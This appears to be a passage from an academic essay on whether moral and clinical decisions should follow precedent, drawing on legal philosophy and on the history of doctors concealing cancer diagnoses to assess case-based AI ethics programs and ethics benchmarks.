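The most familiar of these reasons is that we should treat like cases alike. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls this maxim a largely useless tautology unless someone supplies a criterion of likeness. Even with a criterion, the maxim does not justify repeating a mistake. If the first clinician wronged one patient, wronging another does not make up for it. Van Wees (2023), in *Roles and the Moral Practice of Precedent*, gives the maxim slightly more credit. Suppose the police arrest two people on false pretences, and a court convicts one and acquits the other on the same evidence. The difference in treatment is a further wrong to the convicted person, but convicting both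 would have been much worse.

Perry (2023), in *Precedent and Fairness*, has a more ingenious argument. The second clinician *believes* that the first one was wrong, but this belief may itself be wrong. If the two have equal ability and the same evidence, each is as likely to be right as the other. Perry also claims that if the first decision was correct, it is fair as well as correct to decide the second case in the same way. The second clinician should therefore follow the precedent if

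p₂ · C < p₁ · (C + F)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second clinicians are right, C is the importance of deciding correctly and F is the importance of deciding fairly. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, this is true whenever fairness has any value at all. Perry compares the choice to picking one of two closed boxes, one of which contains $100, when someone has offered a $50 bonus for finding the money in the right-hand box. If the second clinician is somewhat more likely to be right, by 0.6 to 0.4, following the precedent is still better as long as fairness is more than half as important as correctness.

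The argument is fairly convincing for a court whose members and procedures have hardly changed since the precedent, but it applies less easily to the clinicians. The second clinician may have read the first one's reasons and found a flaw that the first never heard raised. The formula also gives every correct decision the same importance, although some mistakes are much worse than others. If the first clinician had kept the secret, fairness would favour keeping the next secret too, but the risk of a serious infection should easily outweigh that.

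Perry adds that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that fairness matters would be enough to break a tie, because there would be no reason on the other side. In ethics there usually is a reason on the other side. Many people think it is bad in itself to do what one sincerely believes to be wrong, and anyone who gives this view even a small chance of being true has a reason to depart from a precedent they believe to be wrong.

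Equality is much more persuasive when several decisions are equally good. Van Wees imagines that a judge sends Charles to prison, when a slightly longer or shorter term would have been just as reasonable. Camilla then commits the same crime in the same circumstances. If she receives an extra year, nobody can give her a reason for it. Similarly, if a hospital gave one family 48 hours to say goodbye before switching off a ventilator, and nothing makes 48 hours better than 40 or 60, it should not give the next family only 40.

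### Predictability, reliance and effort

Precedents also help people predict decisions and plan around them. Van Wees describes a town's only doctor, who decides afresh each day whether to perform abortions. He performs them on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and conscientiously objects on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Even if he thinks hard every morning, his patients can reasonably ask him to settle on one policy. A patient deciding whether to tell a clinician about an infection has a similar interest in knowing what the clinician will do.

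But any stable practice provides predictability, so predictability is not a reason to keep a bad one. Van Wees thinks predictability can justify following a mistaken decision mainly when decision-makers keep changing their minds. A hospital could also give patients more certainty by publishing a confidentiality policy than by expecting them to work one out from old cases, and it could change the policy after giving notice.

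Reliance raises a further difficulty, which Lamond describes as a kind of circularity. Past decisions create legitimate expectations only if there is already a practice of following them, or some other good reason to do so. A company that buys stationery from a supplier in January does not entitle the supplier to expect another order in June. A patient who confided in a clinician because the hospital had always kept such secrets does have a claim on the hospital. That claim is an ordinary moral reason, which Alexander's natural model can include. It may be decisive in that patient's case, but it does not oblige the hospital to treat future patients the same way once it has warned them.

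Saving effort is a good reason to start from past decisions. As Van Wees says, a doctor doesn't have time to go through all the arguments about abortion every morning before work. But this reason no longer applies once someone has found a serious objection and has time to consider it.

### Holding the same office

None of these reasons explains why I should be consistent with your past actions, even if I should be consistent with my own, a gap that the legal philosopher David Lyons pointed out. In Van Wees's example, if you give one of your children an ice cream for a good deed, fairness may require you to give your other child one for the same deed, but it does not require me to give one to mine.

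Van Wees argues that judges take over some of the commitments of earlier judges on the same court because they act through a shared office. In a parallel example, Anna lets her three children take turns having ice cream, one each week. She then leaves them with their Uncle Toby, who bans ice cream just before the third child's turn. That child has the same complaint against Toby that she would have had against Anna, because he has taken over Anna's role.

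This explains quite well why a hospital ethics committee should take account of decisions it made before its current members joined. It does not explain why someone should follow a stranger's moral decision, since being a moral reasoner is not an office that people hold in turn. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* makes the related point that what counted as appropriate casuistry depended on the casuists' institutional culture as well as their arguments, and that the decline of the Catholic Church made their work harder.

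Even judges on the same court have only a modest duty to follow its earlier decisions. Van Wees thinks they must consider those decisions and explain any departure, but may usually depart from ones they find mistaken. Lower courts have a stronger duty to follow higher ones because the hierarchy lets the best judges settle disputed questions and everyone else rely on the answers. A health service could set up a similar hierarchy of ethics committees. Without one, the two clinicians should take each other's decisions seriously but need not follow them.

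### Paulo's common law of morality

Paulo wants casuists to reason much as common-law judges do. In his version of casuistry, people describe a case, state the moral question, reason about it, give a ruling and derive the result from that ruling. In the case of Jan Baalsrud, the ruling is roughly that a family may put itself at risk to help someone in unprovoked danger if there is a considerable chance of success without sacrificing the family. As people accept more rulings, they can decide more cases by applying a rule directly, and they need analogies only when the rules are unclear or the cases differ.

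Paulo thinks this would make moral reasoning more reliable without making it rigid, since people can still distinguish the rules. Kristen Hessler, who reviewed his book on the subject, finds the proposal plausible. In *The Confluence of Philosophy and Law in Applied Ethics*, she says it makes casuistry more systematic and clarifies how casuists can criticise old norms. But she also expects committed casuists to resist having their method described as rule-based.

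Hessler credits Paulo himself with identifying a more serious problem, casuistry's lack of an authoritative source of norms. A court's ruling constrains later courts because the legal system gives it that power, but nobody authorized Jan's rescuers to make rules for other families.

Paulo argues that we should be consistent because inconsistent moral judgements cannot all be true, and because people who make them seem unreliable and lose their sense of integrity. These are good reasons not to hold two conflicting verdicts at once, but they are not reasons to prefer the older one, so they do not give past decisions authority. In Paulo's example, the mother became consistent by abandoning her first verdict, that the family had to surrender Jan.

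Another of his examples shows how odd it can be to treat moral decisions as binding. During the Second World War, a student asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French. Paulo thinks distinguishing can help with such dilemmas by narrowing the norms of family duty and civic duty so that they no longer conflict. But suppose the student stayed at home, and a second student in exactly the same position joined the Free French. Few people would accuse the second student of ignoring a precedent. Neither student was allocating a benefit or a punishment, so nobody could complain of unequal treatment.

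Paulo's method is therefore more useful to a committee that keeps a common record and has to treat people equally. The committee can use it to build on its decisions, but the committee's authority has to come from somewhere else.

### When doctors hid cancer diagnoses

American doctors once treated it as settled that they should usually hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. In 1961, Donald Oken published a survey of doctors at a Chicago hospital. About 90% preferred not to tell the patient, because they feared that the news would destroy the patient's hope. Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to doctors at another American hospital and published the results in 1979. Of those who replied, 97% preferred to tell.

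A program with a case base from 1960 would have advised concealment even more consistently than the doctors practised it. Suppose doctors had hidden the diagnosis in 90% of the program's cases, and the program retrieved five and followed the majority. If those five were like a random sample, it would recommend concealment more than 99% of the time. A program that used the reason model would also require concealment from every later patient with the same factors, once it had a precedent in which the risk of despair and the lack of any treatment outweighed the patient's wish to know.

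Learning from outcomes might have made things worse. Patients who never found out about their cancer could not complain about being deceived, which kept much of the evidence against the practice out of view. The program would probably have stored their cases as successes, while storing the case of a patient who heard the truth and despaired as a failure.

No single case ended the practice. Better treatments gave doctors more to offer and required patients' cooperation. Courts and research regulations gave more weight to informed consent, medical schools taught students differently, and patients demanded more of a say. Surveys since 1950 had found that most cancer patients wanted to know. Doctors in both of the later surveys said that their policy rested mainly on clinical experience, yet the two policies were opposite, so experience of cases evidently did not settle the question. *Ethical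 analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* lists this kind of change in values between precedents and current cases as a weakness of casuistry.

A case-based program could have matched part of the change. If a new treatment needed the patient's informed consent, that was a new factor in favour of telling the truth, and the old precedents did not cover it. But doctors also began to tell the truth to patients whose cancer was untreatable. These cases had the same factors as before, so the program could have matched the doctors' decisions only if its ranking of those factors changed.

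A broader case base might have helped. Lawyers did not routinely hide hopeless lawsuits from their clients, and a casuist could have asked why doctors should hide hopeless diagnoses from their patients. But a program limited to cancer cases could not have made this comparison, and a program with both kinds of case would still have needed a basis for choosing the lawyers' practice over the doctors'.

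### Ways to revise a settled case

A hospital that wanted to correct its case base would have at least four options:

| Method | What happens to the old decision | How the hospital could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing | It stands, but does not control cases with a relevant difference | Tell patients who must consent to a new treatment |
| Overruling | It stays on record but no longer constrains anyone | Announce that fear of despair does not justify concealment |
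| Deleting | It disappears from the case base | Remove the cases in which doctors hid the truth |
| Reweighting | It counts for less | Halve the weight of each case every ten years |

Distinguishing is the least disruptive option, so a hospital could reasonably let any clinician do it. But clinicians would have to treat the old decision as correct, as the reason model requires. A doctor could not cite the new patient's wish to know as a difference if the patient in the old case had also wanted to know.

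Overruling allows people to say openly that the old decision was wrong. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Alexander and Sherwin (2004) consider the main drawback of binding rules to be their apparent resistance to change, and offer the power to overrule as part of the answer. It is hard to say when to overrule, and Alexander (2011) concludes in *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength* that no algorithm for this is available. Roth (2003) acknowledges that the formal model of case comparison in *Case-based reasoning in the law* does not capture departures from precedents with undesirable consequences, which the law normally leaves to judges' discretion.

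Perry's useful rule of thumb is that a court should overrule itself when it is in a better position than the earlier court was, for instance because the old rule has proved unworkable, the facts have changed, or more judges have had more time to consider the question. By this standard, a hospital in 1979 had good grounds to overrule its old practice, since it knew much more about what patients wanted. The standard is harder to apply when people have the same facts but come to weigh them differently. Perry allows that courts may become better at evaluating moral questions over time, but people whose moral views have changed nearly always think the change was an improvement.

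Deleting the old cases would stop the program from repeating them, but staff could no longer find out what the hospital used to do and why it stopped. Decisions that relied on the deleted cases might also remain. Reweighting would keep the old cases but give them less weight. With the rule in the table, 90 concealments from 20 years ago would count as much as 22.5 new cases, so 23 recent disclosures would outweigh them. But doctors would first have to make those 23 disclosures against the program's advice. A sound old decision, such as one that required consent for research, would lose weight just as quickly.

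A body with the standing to decide the original question, such as the hospital's ethics committee, should have the right to overrule past decisions, and it should hear from patients before doing so. The people who maintain the software could delete or reweight cases without anyone noticing. The hospital should require the committee's approval for these changes, because changing the weights can reverse a verdict as effectively as a public decision can.

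### Whose verdicts count

Patients had little part in the old consensus on concealing cancer diagnoses. Suppose that 90% of doctors favoured concealment but only 10% of patients did, which is close to what the early surveys found. In a panel of 80 doctors and 20 patients, 74% would vote for concealment, but in a panel of 20 doctors and 80 patients, only 26% would. The majority label would change from "conceal" to "tell" without anyone changing their mind.

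The label also omits the size of the majority. A program that stores only "conceal" treats a vote of 51 to 49 like a unanimous one, and has no record of whether the dissenters were mostly patients. Designers could store the full count, the voters' reasons and the groups they belonged to. Chen and Zhang did part of this by separating people who had been targets of toxic content from those who had only seen it. But if a program must give one recommendation, somebody still has to decide whose verdict it should follow.

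LaCroix and Luccioni, in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), argue that it is impossible to benchmark whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark scores performance on a dataset, so it needs correct answers. As Demaree-Cotton and colleagues pointed out about METHAD, no later test could confirm that an answer to an ethical question is correct.

LaCroix and Luccioni also object to using moral dilemmas as test questions. Philosophers devised the trolley cases to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions. Most people would divert a trolley to save five people at the cost of one, but would not push someone off a footbridge for the same result. A utilitarian would do both, while a Kantian would at least refuse to push. Marking one answer as correct in a benchmark means taking a side in the dispute that the example was meant to expose. LaCroix and Luccioni think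 that such benchmarks also assume moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, without defending it. They would rather ask which values a system follows, and whose they are.

LaCroix and Luccioni's argument is strongest against a single score for how ethical a system is, and weaker against narrower tests. A program that rejected the paradigm of the brain-dead patient would be mistaken by almost any hospital's standards. Testers can also measure how well a program follows the verdicts of a named group, as they do with the NSPE opinions. LaCroix and Luccioni could accept such a test as a measure of the group's values.

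### In defence of published precedents

The history of cancer diagnoses gives a reason to publish decisions. The doctors Oken surveyed relied largely on personal conviction and experience that nobody else could examine. If an ethics committee had published an opinion that the truth would drive most patients to despair, critics could have asked for the evidence and pointed to surveys in which patients said they wanted to know. Junior doctors could have disputed a specific claim rather than only the habits of senior colleagues.

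Published precedents also make it easier to notice favouritism. If a hospital tells a wealthy patient the truth and hides it from a poor one, the poor patient's family can cite the first case and demand an explanation, even if the first decision is not binding. The hospital may reply that it has changed its policy, but it then has to apply the new policy to the next wealthy patient too.

A professional board has a recognised mandate to interpret its profession's code, so it can expect members to follow its interpretations. Engineers who join a society accept its code and can campaign to change it. The mandate gives them a reason to comply with a ruling they consider slightly mistaken, particularly if clients and other engineers rely on a common standard. The mandate does not extend to people outside the profession, who never accepted the code, and it would not justify an engineer in following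 a ruling that endangered the public.

Mandates can also conflict. *Australia II* applies the NSPE code and the code of KIVI, the Dutch engineering society, to the design of the yacht that won the America's Cup in 1983. Two Dutch researchers had worked on its winged keel, but discovered that the patent application would list the Australian designer Ben Lexcen as the sole inventor. KIVI's code gave them a duty to intervene, but NSPE's did not. The codes also differ on whether engineers may ever lie to the public about such a keel, since NSPE's prohibits all public lies and KIVI's prohibits only most of them. Suspending moral judgement wherever professional codes disagree, and considering only what the law requires, would not tell the researchers whether they owed it to anyone to speak up.
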